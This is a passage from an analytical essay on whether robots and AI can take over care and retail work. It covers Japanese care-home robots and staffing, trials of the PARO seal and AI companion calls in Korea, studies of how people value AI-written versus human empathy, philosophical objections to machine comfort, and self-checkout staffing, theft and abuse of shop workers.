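Better retention can explain a small increase in the number of carers. About 15% of care workers leave a home each year. Robots reduce this by about four percentage points, according to the appendix's estimate, which isn't statistically significant. If hiring stayed the same, a home would have 4% more carers after a year, which is in line with the second study. A 28% increase would take more than a decade, and the subsidies were only two years old in 2017.

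The subsidies themselves can't have paid for the extra carers. Twelve people working 20 hours a week at 965 yen an hour cost about 12 million yen a year, and the usual subsidy was at most 100,000 yen per robot.

Robots might also free enough time for a home to take more residents, and then it would need more carers. This fits the second study, in which homes with more monitoring or transfer robots had more residents, higher revenue and longer waiting lists. It doesn't fit the first, which compared homes with similar residents and found no effect on revenue growth. Custodial homes, where people usually stay until they die, were already 97% full and had little room for more residents.

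Well-run homes may buy robots earlier than others. In 2017, 59% of homes with robots were trying to improve wages to keep staff, compared with 45% of homes without them. This tendency could explain much of the association in the second study, but it could explain the first study's result only if well-run homes were concentrated in the prefectures with generous subsidies.

The explanation that best fits the first study is that homes split full-time jobs into part-time ones. The 2021 paper estimated that robots reduced the share of a home's revenue that went on wages by 7.7 percentage points. In a home that spent 60% of its revenue on wages, that share would fall to 52.3%. If revenue stayed the same and the number of staff rose by 26%, average pay per person would fall by about 31%. Care workers on little more than the minimum wage can't have taken an hourly pay cut of that size, so many staff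 must have been working fewer hours, and total hours of care may not have risen.

This calculation combines separate estimates, each with its own errors, but Eggleston and colleagues similarly say that the effect on full-time-equivalent staffing "may be neutral" if homes are replacing each full-time worker with more than one part-timer. It is therefore misleading to describe the result as 28% more care. Many of the workers may be happy with this arrangement. In the survey, more than 60% of non-regular nurses and care workers in custodial homes did not want regular jobs.

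### What James Wright saw

The anthropologist James Wright's book *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023) describes his fieldwork in the late 2010s at a Japanese care home that was trying out several care robots. He found that the robots could add work and reduce contact with residents. Carers soon gave up on a lifting robot because wheeling it from room to room took too long and left them less time with the people they were lifting. Staff also had to supervise the companion robots.

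Much of this is compatible with the surveys. In 2017, nearly 15% of homes had monitoring robots, such as bed sensors, but only 3.3% had transfer machines that the carer didn't wear. The average effect of "robots" that year is therefore mostly the effect of sensors, which staff don't have to wheel around the home. The 2017 analysis also treated a home as either having robots or not, so a lifting machine that staff rarely used counted as much as one they used every morning.

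Wright's findings may help explain the rise in staffing. Reviews that Eggleston and colleagues cite found that robots have technical problems, need maintenance and require staff to help residents interact with them, so a home that uses robots may need more workers. But this extra work was probably not the main reason for the hiring, because it would likely have made staff harder to keep, and managers reported less trouble keeping them.

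The two kinds of evidence disagree about contact with residents. Lee and colleagues concluded that as robots took over a larger share of certain tasks, carers moved their effort to "human touch" work, while Wright saw a machine take time away from that work. The machines or the staff's skill with them may have improved by 2022. Managers, who had chosen the robots, may also have been too optimistic. In a survey of more than 700 managers in January 2020, about 86% agreed that wearable transfer robots reduce workers' physical burden, but the managers weren't usually the ones wearing them. One home can't show how often carers abandon a robot, but Wright could see things there that a manager might not mention on a questionnaire.

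### Does the freed time reach residents?

Lee says in Engineers Ireland's *Study using robots in nursing homes brings about higher staff retention* that robots can move carers towards tasks involving "human touch, empathy and dexterity". The reductions in restraints and pressure ulcers are the best evidence that this happens. Staff who know at once when a resident gets up have less reason to restrain her, and preventing ulcers requires someone to turn bedridden residents or help them out of bed. If homes had used all the saved time to cut staff, restraint use and pressure ulcers would probably have increased.

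But these measures cover physical care, and a resident can have healthy skin and nobody to talk to. A resident who is asleep loses nothing when a sensor replaces a night visit, and she may sleep better. If she is lying awake and frightened, the visit might have been her only company until morning. A count of room visits does not distinguish between these two cases.

Nursing staff are fairly willing to let robots do heavy or indirect work but worry about robots that bathe, feed or comfort people, according to a 2024 review that Eggleston and colleagues cite. This worry is reasonable because a resident also gets half an hour of a carer's attention during a bath. If a robot took over the bath, the resident would have less human contact unless the home set aside that time for her in another way. Contact would not fall if the robot only supported her weight while the carer stayed with her.

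ITIF also reports that the number of full-time care workers fell by 3% in the second study, although total employment rose. With more part-time staff, residents with dementia may see more carers for shorter periods and find it harder to recognise any of them. But lower turnover should mean that they lose fewer of the carers they know.

### Staffing minimums

A legal minimum staffing level could stop homes from using robots as a reason to cut staff too far. Japan requires nursing homes to have at least one carer or nurse for every three residents. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each, so a home at the minimum would have only about one person on duty for every thirteen residents.

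In practice, homes employed many more carers and nurses than the law required. Eggleston and colleagues found an average of 1.2 residents per carer or nurse in custodial homes and 1.5 in homes that specialise in rehabilitation. These figures count part-time staff the same as full-time staff and may include people who work in other services on the same site, so the real margin above the legal minimum is smaller. Even so, most homes could probably have cut staff legally in 2017 if robots had made carers unnecessary, but the number of carers didn't fall.

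Japan has since tied the minimum more closely to technology. In April 2024 it began to let some private care homes, of a different type from those in the 2017 study, operate with 0.9 staff for every three residents. To qualify, a home has to use monitoring sensors and other technology and show that care and working conditions haven't suffered. For 90 residents, the minimum falls from 30 staff to 27. A home that uses this rule to reduce its staff is using some of the time its machines save to make the cut.

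The United States has gone further in removing protection, for reasons that had little to do with robots. A federal rule issued in 2024 would have required 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day, most of it from nursing aides. In July 2025 Congress blocked enforcement until 2034, and in December the government repealed the rule. Nursing homes had argued that they couldn't find or afford enough staff, which is also why Japan subsidises robots.

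The Japanese researchers would need carers' hours per resident to settle whether robots led to more care. If a home replaces one full-time carer with two who each work half the week, its headcount goes up by one, but its residents get no extra help.

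## Can a machine take over the company and comfort that carers give?

Researchers who filmed nursing-home residents with dementia in Australia mostly saw them sitting, wandering, lying down or sleeping. A companion robot or a chatbot could fill some of those empty hours, but critics object for three reasons. Some say machines can't comfort anyone. Others say machines can, but that people value the comfort less once they know a machine provided it. A third group says something is missing even if the person is content. Experiments can test the first two objections. The third depends on what makes a life go well, so experiments alone can't settle it.

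### A robot seal and a soft toy

The filming was part of a trial of PARO, a robot that looks like a baby harp seal. It weighs about as much as a newborn baby, and it moves its flippers, blinks and makes seal noises when somebody strokes it or talks to it. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, recruited 415 residents in 28 homes and randomly assigned each home to one of three groups. Residents in the first group got PARO for 15 minutes, three times a week, for ten weeks. The second group got the same seal with its robotic features switched off, which made it a soft toy. The third got their usual care.

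A research assistant introduced the PARO seal from a script, left the resident to do whatever they liked with it, and came back to collect it. According to Moyle and colleagues, all previous PARO studies had used a person to encourage the residents. This made it hard to tell whether residents were responding to the robot or to the person showing it to them.

The researchers reported their results as effect sizes, meaning the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. With an effect size of 0.2, which counts as small, the average person in the higher-scoring group scores above about 58% of the other group. With a medium effect size of 0.6, the figure is about 73%.

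| Comparison | What changed | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| PARO and soft toy | Residents looked at PARO more | 0.61 |
| PARO and soft toy | Residents talked more with PARO | 0.29 |
| PARO and soft toy | Pleasure, agitation | No clear difference |
| PARO and usual care | More pleasure | 0.20 |
| PARO and usual care | Less agitation on video | 0.12 |
| PARO and usual care | Agitation as rated by staff | No clear difference |

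Residents evidently found the robot more interesting than the toy, but it did not make them measurably happier or calmer than the toy did. In a separate week-by-week analysis, PARO's effect on pleasure compared with usual care fell from 0.78 in the first week to 0.60 in the fifth and 0.35 in the tenth. The benefit was gone five weeks after the sessions ended.

These results show that a machine can comfort some people, but they are a weak argument for buying one. Moyle and colleagues suggest that a soft toy may be enough when money is short. They also say that homes should use PARO while staff are busy elsewhere, not to replace staff time. The trial couldn't show how PARO compares with a carer, because no group of residents spent the same 15 minutes with a person.

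A more recent trial also kept staff out of the sessions as far as possible. In *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026) asked staff in six Japanese group homes to put PARO on a table in the common room and announce that it was there. Staff then stepped in only to help residents reach it or to stop one person from monopolising it. Some homes held hour-long sessions once a week and others three times a week, for a month.

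Among the 85 residents who finished the trial, the difference in symptoms such as agitation and anxiety could have been due to chance. Staff in the homes that used the robot three times a week did report significantly less strain from those symptoms. But the staff who filled in the forms knew how often the robot was used, Covid cut the trial short, and one of the researchers works at the institute that developed PARO. Every home used the robot, so the trial only compared less frequent use with more frequent use.

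### Talking machines and loneliness

A chatbot might do more for loneliness than a robot seal because it can hold a conversation. Satake, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, combined ten studies of older people who had used robots, voice assistants or chatbots. Loneliness fell by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

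That figure compares the same people before and after, so it doesn't show that the machines caused the change. People often join a study when they are especially lonely, and some would feel better a few months later anyway. Everyone who assessed the results knew who had used a machine. Some of the devices also offered video calls, so their users may have felt less lonely because they were talking to other people.

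The review is also a poor guide to current AI. Only one of its 17 studies used a large language model, the technology behind modern chatbots, and that study lacked the data needed for the combined estimate.

Randomised trials avoid the before-and-after problem, but very few exist. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combines three, with 95 people using AI agents and 95 in comparison groups. The best estimate was a reduction in loneliness of 0.67, but the confidence interval ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23, which is wide enough to include an enormous benefit or serious harm. ICT&Health's *When no one calls, AI does* reports that the researchers rated this evidence as low certainty.

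South Korea has adopted automated care calls without waiting for better trials. CareCall, a service from the internet company Naver, telephones older people, asks about their meals, sleep and health, and chats with them. By March 2025 it was serving about 30,000 people through 140 institutions. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Beneficial effect of artificial intelligence care call on memory and depression*, followed 80 people with dementia who received two calls a week for 31 weeks. Their median score on a 15-point depression scale fell from 8.5 to 6.0.

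The average CareCall conversation lasts about a minute and a half, so 63 calls add up to roughly 95 minutes of talk in seven months. So little conversation is unlikely to have relieved depression by itself. Users may have been reassured that somebody would notice if they didn't pick up. Or their scores may have fallen for reasons unrelated to the calls, which the study couldn't rule out because it had no comparison group.

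Another Korean product, Hyodol, is a talking doll that acts as a loving grandchild. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, studied 278 people, 93% of whom lived alone. After about six months, their average loneliness score fell from 44.0 to 41.3 on a scale from 20 to 80, an effect size of 0.29. But the participants had started receiving home care at about the same time as the doll, and psychological researchers had interviewed them by video about their symptoms. Some of the improvement may be due to the carers and researchers.

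A larger Korean trial should give a clearer answer. According to its entry in the ISRCTN trial registry, *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence care call service for older adults* (2025), it enrolled 400 participants and randomly assigned some of the older people to receive AI calls twice a week for 12 weeks on top of their usual care. The main outcome is loneliness, and the researchers intend to publish by March 2027. Both groups continue to get home visits and phone calls from staff, so the trial can show whether AI calls add something to human contact, but not whether they could replace it.

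### The same words from a person

Researchers can test whether people value comfort less when a machine provides it by keeping the words the same and changing only the name of the sender. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test, using supportive messages that AI had written. The project included nine studies with over 6,000 participants, according to Hebrew University, where it was based. People rated identical messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had sent them.

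The gap came mainly from messages that expressed shared feeling and care. This makes sense, because "I feel for you" is a statement about the sender and is untrue if the sender feels nothing, while a tip about sleeping better is equally useful whoever sends it.

Participants who wanted emotional engagement consistently chose a human over AI. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that some were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get an immediate one from a chatbot. Readers of the AI-written short story offered almost as much to finish it when they knew AI had written it as when they didn't. People seem to care more about who wrote something when they want sympathy than when they want entertainment.

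An organisation could try to avoid the penalty by not telling people that AI wrote its messages. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute notes that being open about AI may reduce engagement, but hiding it is dishonest and may not work. When participants suspected that AI had helped with a supposedly human message, they found the message less empathic and supportive.

That suspicion can also harm people who write their own messages. Anat Perry, one of the researchers, warns in BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that messages may stop seeming sincere as people begin to assume that AI wrote them all. If bereaved families learn that a nursing home uses AI to draft its letters to them, they may doubt the letters that carers wrote themselves. The home would do better to label its automatic messages clearly and not use AI for those meant to console. Comfort given in person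 doesn't raise this doubt, because the resident can see the carer.

Nobody knows whether the gap shrinks as people get used to AI. Rubin and colleagues found it again when they varied the length of the replies, the delay before them, the number of iterations and the AI model, but these experiments are very different from living with a device for months. Some owners of the Hyodol doll knit clothes for it and tuck it in at night, so people can become attached to a machine over time, but nobody has compared their attachment with what they would feel for a human visitor.

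There is reason to expect at least part of the gap to last. People stopped fearing automatic lifts because experience corrected their mistaken belief that the lifts were unsafe. If people discount an AI's sympathy because they think it doesn't care about them, and they are right, there is no mistake for experience to correct, though they may stop thinking about it.

### Comfort based on a mistake

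Philosophers object that a contented user may still be missing something. In *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006), Robert and Linda Sparrow argue that people want to be cared about, not merely to feel that they are. A robot doesn't care about anyone, so an old woman who is happy because she believes her robot loves her is mistaken, and she doesn't have what she wanted. On this view, giving her the robot deceives her, even if she never finds out.

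One reply is that many users aren't deceived. A woman who knits a hat for a doll presumably knows it is a doll, just as people who cry at a film know that the characters are played by actors. The Sparrows would call this sentimentality, which they also consider a moral failing because it indulges feelings that don't fit the facts. That seems too strict, since most people indulge such feelings every week without harm.

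The argument has more force for people with severe dementia, who may not be able to tell what the device is. The residents in the Australian trial scored on average only about 7 out of 30 on a test of cognitive impairment, so some of them may have thought PARO was alive. The harm to them is harder to judge. Someone who believes for fifteen minutes that she is holding a live seal doesn't make decisions based on that belief or neglect a real friend because of it.

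Design also matters. A robot seal makes no claims about itself, while a doll that speaks as a loving grandchild encourages a false belief about a relationship its owner may badly want. CareCall's developers trained the system not to talk as if it were the user's child. A fair rule would be to tell people what the device is whenever they can understand, and to see whether it still comforts them. If someone can't understand, their relatives may know what they would have thought of it.

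The Sparrows also argue that robots may deprive old people of real contact. They point out that even a cleaning robot can leave an old person lonelier, if the cleaner was one of the few people who came to the house. Unlike their argument about deception, this is a prediction about what managers will do, so evidence can count against it. Japanese nursing homes with robots did not employ fewer carers, and in Seoul's pilot of CareCall the automatic calls were added to calls from officials. But pilots often have extra money and staff. A council that has paid for both kinds of call for three years may well decide to cut back on the officials' calls because they are more expensive.

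### What carers gain, and what it is to be seen

Care may also be good for the person who gives it. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, in *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011), argues that people develop empathy and a sense of reciprocity partly by looking after others. If a society handed all its care to machines, its people might become worse at noticing what others need. The perfect-machine test would not capture this loss, because it covers only what users would lose.

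An obvious objection is that a resident's helplessness does not exist to improve her carer's character. Many carers also never chose the role, and exhaustion can make them less kind. Vallor recognises this and thinks machines could support carers who would otherwise burn out. Her test is whether machines help people care well or relieve them of caring altogether. A robot that does the lifting while the carer talks to the resident would pass. Japanese staff reported less strain when PARO came more often, which would also count in its favour if better trials confirm it.

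For *The Last Human Job* (2024), the sociologist Allison Pugh interviewed and observed people in jobs such as therapy, medicine, teaching and hairdressing. She found that these jobs share a task she calls connective labour, in which the worker tries to understand another person emotionally and lets that person know they have been understood. Pugh argues that people get dignity from this, and often a sense of purpose, because another human being has taken the trouble to see them.

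This would explain why the label matters so much in the experiments. An AI can write a sentence that shows an accurate understanding of someone's grief, but it can't assure the reader that another person has thought about that grief. Pugh's account also implies that being seen involves some risk. Another person's acceptance means something because they might have judged you harshly.

Korean care workers describe their work in a similar way. For *What constitutes good care in the context of depopulating rural Korea?*, Park, Jang and Hwang (2026) interviewed 16 village care managers who link older people with health services, welfare and monitoring technology. The managers thought the technology helped with safety and access but couldn't replace human interaction. One said the key was to make people "feel understood and comforted", and that care was more than cleaning or laundry. The managers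 were unlikely to call themselves replaceable, and the researchers did not ask the older people for their views.

Pugh's evidence shows that many people value being seen by another person, but not that everyone wants this from a paid carer, or wants it all day. A resident with a large, attentive family may be happy for a machine to keep her company for an afternoon. She is missing something important only if nobody sees her at any other time.

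### The case for the machine

The risk of being judged is also a reason to prefer a machine. Someone who needs help on the toilet may not want another person there, especially one they will see again at lunch. A device that let them manage alone would protect their dignity in a way that even a tactful carer can't. People may also tell a machine things they would be ashamed to tell a nurse.

A machine can reduce privacy as well as protect it. Hyodol shares its monitoring data with users' guardians and local welfare centres. A person who confides in the doll may not realise that the welfare centre can learn something about the conversation. In Kim, Hwang and colleagues' (2024) *The Experience of Social Workers in Big Data–Based Care Services*, Korean officials and social workers said that privacy concerns made people reluctant to accept AI calls, speakers and sensors.

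Machines also don't lose patience. A man with dementia may ask twenty times in an afternoon when his wife is coming, and a tired carer will probably answer the twentieth question less gently than the first. People tend to sympathise more with those they like, so a rude resident may get less warmth from staff than a charming one who needs it less, whereas a machine can treat them both the same.

Constant availability may matter even more. Participants in an online study can wait a week for a human reply, but a resident who wakes up frightened at three in the morning can't. If the only carer on duty is helping somebody else, the resident's alternative to the machine is being alone.

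For much of the day in many homes, a resident would get a rushed carer or nobody, so it is unfair to compare a chatbot with an attentive carer who has plenty of time. Pugh found that schedules, scripts and record-keeping often leave little room for the connection that workers want to make. When an organisation has already made its staff behave like machines, little seems to be lost by replacing them.

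Pugh is rightly wary of the argument that a machine is better than nothing. When a home is short of staff, the reason is often a decision about money, and a robot in the day room can make that decision easier to defend. That is a reason to protect staff hours, but not to take the robot away from a woman who would otherwise sit alone until supper. A home could use companion devices only when nobody would have come, and publish how many hours its carers spend with residents so that families can see whether those hours fell after the devices arrived.

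### Someone who will ask about it

A short automatic call may also do more good if the user knows that a person will hear about it. In *Supportive Accountability*, Mohr, Cuijpers and Lehman (2011) modelled why people keep using a digital health programme when a human supports them. For example, a woman with an exercise app is more likely to do her exercises on Thursday if she expects her coach to ask about them in their weekly call on Friday.

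For this to work, the user has to see the coach as trustworthy, well-meaning and competent, and she should help decide what the coach expects of her. The coach should mainly ask what she did, such as whether she completed three sessions, rather than whether her blood pressure fell. Here, unlike in the accountability role, the user answers to the coach. The coach's job is a form of care because the coach provides attention.

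Researchers have often used the supportive accountability model but have tested it only in part. *Application of the Supportive Accountability Model in Digital Health Interventions* (Kwok, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 36 studies of digital programmes with human supporters, who included nurses, trained coaches, people with similar health problems and members of the research team. Of the 22 studies that said they used the model, 21 described how they held people to account, but 14 did not explain how they would build a bond between the user and the supporter. Few checked whether users thought their supporters were trustworthy or knowledgeable.

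The randomised trial in *Does Brief Telephone Support Improve Engagement With a Web-Based Weight Management Intervention?* measured whether telephone coaching made users of a weight-loss website feel more accountable. The coached group did not feel significantly more accountable than the uncoached group, but many participants had dropped out by the time accountability was measured, so the trial could have missed a real effect. The uncoached group also felt moderately accountable, perhaps because the website prompted them to record their progress every week and gave them tailored feedback. A well-designed program may be able to produce some of this feeling without a coach.

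Korea's call services combine a machine with human follow-up. When someone misses a CareCall call, the system tries up to three times and then reports the missed call to the public institution responsible. Oh reported in *SKT Checks on Seoul Citizens with AI Call Service 'Nugu Bizcall'* that Seoul had started a similar service that called people living alone once a week, and that local officials could visit if necessary. In the city's CareCall pilot, part-time workers monitored the recordings and telephoned people who seemed unwell. The workers interviewed about the pilot were each responsible for 20 to 28 users.

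Jang, Ji and colleagues tested a programme of AI speakers and AI phone calls in rural Korea, and 186 of 214 older people (87%) continued to take part. Depression and anxiety fell. Family and other carers were less likely to feel that they were the only support, though they did not feel less burdened overall.

This fits the model but isn't strong evidence for it. Answering the telephone is much easier than logging in to a website, so people might have kept answering even if no human had followed up. A visit after three missed calls is also closer to surveillance than to a coach's friendly question. To separate these explanations, a Korean city could give half its users a named social worker who asks about the calls at each visit, and follow up with the other half only in emergencies. If the model is right, the people with a named worker should be answering more calls after six months.

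### How much human work is left

Automatic calls seem to save little staff time. NAVER (2026) published an evaluation of CareCall by researchers at Yonsei University, who valued its social benefits at 14.4 billion won in the institutions they surveyed. Only about 15 million won of this came from staff spending less time on the telephone, which is about 840 hours in total at the 17,842 won an hour the researchers used for a civil servant's pay.

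Most of the claimed benefit came from preventing suicides and solitary deaths, and this part of the calculation isn't credible. The researchers multiplied the number of risks that CareCall detected by the full social cost of a death, as if everyone it flagged would otherwise have died. Their finding that solitary deaths rose less in areas that used CareCall is more interesting, but those areas might have been making other efforts to prevent such deaths.

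Automatic monitoring can even create work. *Detection of depression risk among older adults using home-deployed socially assistive robots* describes a model that uses data from Hyodol dolls to identify people who might be depressed. The model caught most of those at risk but also flagged many who weren't. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users are at risk and the system wrongly flags 40% of the other 800. Staff would have to follow up 320 people who aren't at risk. Still, a call from a social worker may help someone who is lonely but not depressed more than anything else the system does.

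The part-time workers in Seoul had a control role when they checked the recordings for warning signs the software had missed. Better software would reduce that work. They were in a care role when they rang a man who had stopped eating and talked to him about it, and better software would probably flag more people for them to ring.

Some people will need a visit because the calls don't suit them. Khor and Choi, in *Typologies of older adult engagement with AI check-in calls*, found such varied patterns of use among CareCall's users that they recommend checking whether the service suits a person before starting it. Choi, Khor and colleagues (2026), in *Who is left behind?*, found that some older people in rural Korea never engage with the calls at all. For them, the machine can only report that nobody answered, so that a person can visit.

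## What do shop staff do once customers serve themselves, and should the law keep them?

A self-service till does little more than the old till did. Customers now scan and bag the goods themselves, unpaid and without training. Moradi, Levy and Cheyre (2024) argue in *Pseudo-Automation* that such machines don't really automate the work and change the cashier's job more than they remove it.

Even so, self-checkouts handled 54% of transactions at the 39 retailers in a 2026 study led by the criminologist Matt Hopkins at the University of Leicester. They took only 41% of sales, according to RetailDetail, because customers with a lot of shopping more often go to a staffed checkout.

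For ECR Retail Loss' *Working on the ‘Front Line’ of Retail Self-checkout* (2022), Adrian Beck surveyed 6,170 people who look after these machines at nine large retailers. One retailer supplied half the answers, and ECR Retail Loss is a group that retailers use to study theft and waste, so the questions lean towards those subjects. With that caution, here is what is left of the job:

| Work left for staff | Role | How much of it there is |
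|---|---|---|
| Clearing errors | Control | 56% deal with weight alerts many times an hour |
| Checking customers' age | Control | 62% do this many times an hour |
| Deterring theft | Control | About a third see deliberate non-scanning at least hourly |
| Helping people who can't use the machine | Care | 55% rank helping shoppers first among their duties |
| Talking | Care | The survey didn't ask |

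The 55% overstates the care role, since a customer whose barcode won't scan also needs help. If a till never made a mistake, detected every unscanned item and could confirm a customer's age, the attendant would have only the tasks in the last two rows left to do. The other three tasks take up most of an attendant's time in a busy hour.

Moradi and colleagues interviewed 22 current and former cashiers in the United States about how it feels to staff self-checkout machines. The cashiers were used to a familiar routine of serving one customer at a time, but at the machines they had several at once, and nearly every conversation began with a problem. The ordinary checkouts became harder too, because the customers who still used them had the most shopping. One manager of a small shop on a military base had asked for a third employee to replace someone who had retired, and instead got a self-checkout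 machine, jokingly introduced as "your third employee".

### What the machines lose

The Leicester study found that shop losses rose by 22% on average in the first year after retailers introduced self-checkout. The Grocer adds that losses were 33% higher in shops with the machines than in shops without them. The 33% difference is weaker evidence that the machines increase losses, because large, busy shops are more likely to have them and might lose more anyway. But losses in some of the shops in the Leicester study may have been rising before they introduced self-checkout.

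Nobody knows how much of this is theft. Retailers' estimates in the study ranged from 6% to 80% of self-checkout losses. The attendants in Beck's survey thought about half was deliberate, but they also can't know what customers intend. Missed scans occur in 1% to 4.8% of transactions and cost €2.50 each on average. A walkaway, in which the customer leaves without paying for anything, is much rarer but costs €88.

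A rough calculation shows why shops employ so few attendants. Suppose one person looks after six machines, each serving 20 customers an hour who spend €20 apiece. Missed scans would cost the shop between €3 and €14 an hour. A 2018 estimate, also for ECR Retail Loss, put the extra loss from all causes at about 1% of what customers spend at the machines, or €24 an hour here. A second attendant who costs €20 an hour would have to prevent more than four-fifths of that loss to cover that cost.

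### What an attentive attendant changes

People plausibly steal less when somebody is watching, but most of the evidence comes from the staff themselves. *Dishonest behavior at self-service checkouts*, an interview study of 26 self-checkout staff, reports that they noticed more theft when the machines were busy and staff were less of a presence. A grocery cashier told Moradi and colleagues that thieves sometimes work in pairs, with one setting off an alert on purpose so that the other can walk out with the goods while the attendant deals with it.

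In Beck's survey, 96% of attendants thought extra staff would help with losses, though he notes that few workers would turn down extra help. When asked to pick one remedy, 37% chose more staff, 16% better machines and 14% checks at the exit. Supermarkets could get better evidence on whether extra staff help by varying the number of attendants from shift to shift, since many already have cameras that detect missed scans.

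There are better figures for equipment than for staff. When a screen prompts customers to check or rescan an item, more than 80% correct the mistake. One retailer had 28% fewer walkaways after it installed exit gates. Monitors that show customers their own faces cut losses by 12%. These results come from retailers that had paid for the equipment, and the University of Leicester gives no comparable figure for adding a member of staff, so they don't show that equipment works better than staff. But they suggest that deterring theft will need fewer people as the equipment improves, as one would expect of a control role.

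Colin Peacock of ECR Retail Loss told The Grocer that most of the loss comes from "ordinary people making everyday mistakes". If he is right, an attendant who helps people scan their shopping prevents more loss than one who watches for thieves. The cashiers whom Moradi and colleagues interviewed also tried to prevent loss by being helpful. Some disguised their watching as extra service, standing close to a customer they suspected and offering to help. Others blamed the machine for an error they suspected was deliberate, so that the customer could correct it without embarrassment.

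### Customers who take it out on the attendant

In Beck's survey, 32% of those who answered the question said violence or verbal abuse happened at least weekly around their machines. The figure was 44% among people who worked there every day. Attendants with more machines to look after also reported more incidents. Beck thinks customers get angrier when they wait longer for help, though busy city shops may have both more machines and more trouble.

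*Campaign To End Violence And Abuse Against Retail Workers Survey Results 2025* (2026), from the shopworkers' union Usdaw, covers British shopworkers of all kinds. Of the 8,980 people who took part, 78% had been verbally abused in the past year, 54% threatened and 11% assaulted, up from 5% in 2019. Customers' frustration was as common a trigger as shoplifting. Lack of staff was the leading source of frustration, at 43%, and problems with self-service checkouts accounted for between a quarter and a third. One worker quoted in Usdaw's *Frustrated shoppers and criminals continue to have a heavy impact* (2026) said customers hate the machines and staff get verbal abuse every day as a result.

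A union that campaigns for higher staffing has reason to emphasise these answers, and its own representatives conducted many of the interviews. *Please Wait, Help is on the Way* (Eom and Schneider, 2024), an American academic survey of over 14,000 workers at large retail and food companies, found a similar pattern. Among those who said their workplace was always short of staff, 25% often or always felt bullied by customers, compared with 11% of the rest.

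The link with the machines themselves was much weaker. Workers in shops with self-checkout were 12% more likely to report frequent bullying, which would turn a rate of 15% into about 17%. They were also more likely to say their shop was always understaffed (29% against 23%). So the bigger problem may be that managers cut too many staff when they install the machines. But workers who dislike their jobs may complain about both the staffing and the customers, and the survey recruited people through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram.

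There may be cheaper ways to reduce abuse than hiring. *As retail workers brace for the silly season*, from Queensland University of Technology in Australia, describes an experiment in which 600 people read about bad service and saw a picture of a shop worker. They thought a "reasonable" customer would be less likely to shout at the worker if the name badge also said something like "I'm a daughter". A second experiment, with 340 people and badges reading "I'm a local", had a similar result. Neither experiment tested angry customers in a real shop, where the effect could be smaller. Asking workers to reveal personal details so that customers won't abuse them is also an odd solution.

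### Did shops bring people back because customers missed them?

Several large American chains, including Target, Walmart and Dollar General, have cut back on self-checkout. Eom and Schneider say that retailers gave customer satisfaction as the main reason. Moradi and colleagues, writing about some of the same companies, say that retailers often cited theft and other losses. Both accounts may be accurate, because companies speak differently to different audiences, and telling shoppers that they deserve personal service is friendlier than telling them that too many of them steal. Todd Vasos of Dollar General used the word "shrink", the trade's term for lost stock, 37 times on a single call with investors, according to International Supermarket News' *Rethinking Self-Checkouts as Supermarkets Rebalance Customer Experience, Theft Reduction and Labor Efficiency*. Lost stock therefore seems to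 explain Dollar General's decision better than customer satisfaction does.

Booths, a small upmarket chain in the north of England, is a better example of a shop bringing staff back for the human contact. In 2023 it announced that it would remove nearly all its self-service tills. Its managing director said customers found them slow, unreliable and impersonal, though only the last of these complaints is about missing a human.

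People who expect the relational sector to grow often cite Starbucks. In April 2025 its chief executive, Brian Niccol, told investors that the company had been removing staff from its cafés in the hope that equipment would make up for them, and that this had been a mistake. It planned to add staff in thousands of cafés. But baristas also make the drinks, and with sales falling and customers waiting too long, Starbucks needed more staff whether or not customers wanted personal contact. The company's decision a few months later to phase out its pick-up-only shops, which Niccol said lacked warmth, is better evidence that contact mattered. Starbucks was changing its menu, service and seating at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of any recovery is due to friendlier baristas.

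Amazon went further than any of these companies in trying to eliminate the checkout. Its Just Walk Out system uses cameras and sensors to identify what customers pick up, then charges them when they leave. Moradi and colleagues recount a 2024 report by the technology news site *The Information* that about 1,000 workers in India had reviewed roughly 70% of the transactions in 2022. Amazon denied that people were watching shoppers remotely and said the workers were labelling data to improve the system. Either way, the shops needed a lot of expensive equipment and hidden labour.

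In January 2026 Amazon announced that it was closing its own Go and Fresh shops because it had not found a format distinctive and profitable enough to expand. It kept selling the technology to places such as stadiums and hospitals, where people are in a hurry. This suggests that the shops closed because of cost and demand, since customers who objected to the lack of a cashier would have avoided stadium bars too. The Go shops also had staff on the floor. One Amazon job advertisement asked for people to "delight customers by answering questions", which would make them accompanying staff in a shop with no tills.

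Retailers in general are not abandoning self-checkout. Those that remove machines from one shop are often adding them in another, and where self-checkout is available, customers use it for more than half of transactions.

### Shops with nobody in them

In some villages the choice is between an unstaffed shop and no shop. The Swedish company Lifvs opened small shops that look like wooden cabins, which customers unlock with a phone. One is in Hummelsta, a community of about a thousand people that had gone roughly ten years without a grocer. A manager who looked after several shops came by to restock the shelves.

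Shops in such places struggle to cover wages. If a shop assistant costs €20 an hour and eight customers come in that time, each must cover €2.50 of the wage, perhaps on a purchase of milk and bread. An unstaffed shop avoids this cost and can stay open at night. It offers no company and little help, so an old man who can't work the app is no better off. But his neighbour no longer has to drive fifteen kilometres for milk and might bring him some.

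Residents may well miss having the village shop as a place to talk, but they lost that when the last grocer closed, years before the automated shop opened. A rule that every food shop must have a cashier would protect nobody's job in Hummelsta and would probably force the shop to close.

### The slow lane

The Dutch supermarket chain Jumbo instead opened a *kletskassa*, or "chat checkout", in the summer of 2019, where customers can take their time and talk to the cashier. Grocery Dive describes it as part of a government campaign against loneliness. DutchNews (2021) reported that the Netherlands had about 1.3 million people over 75, more than half of whom said they regularly felt lonely. Retail Insight Network's *How a Dutch supermarket turned checkout lanes into social spaces* reports that six years after the first one opened, hundreds of shops had permanent chat checkouts.

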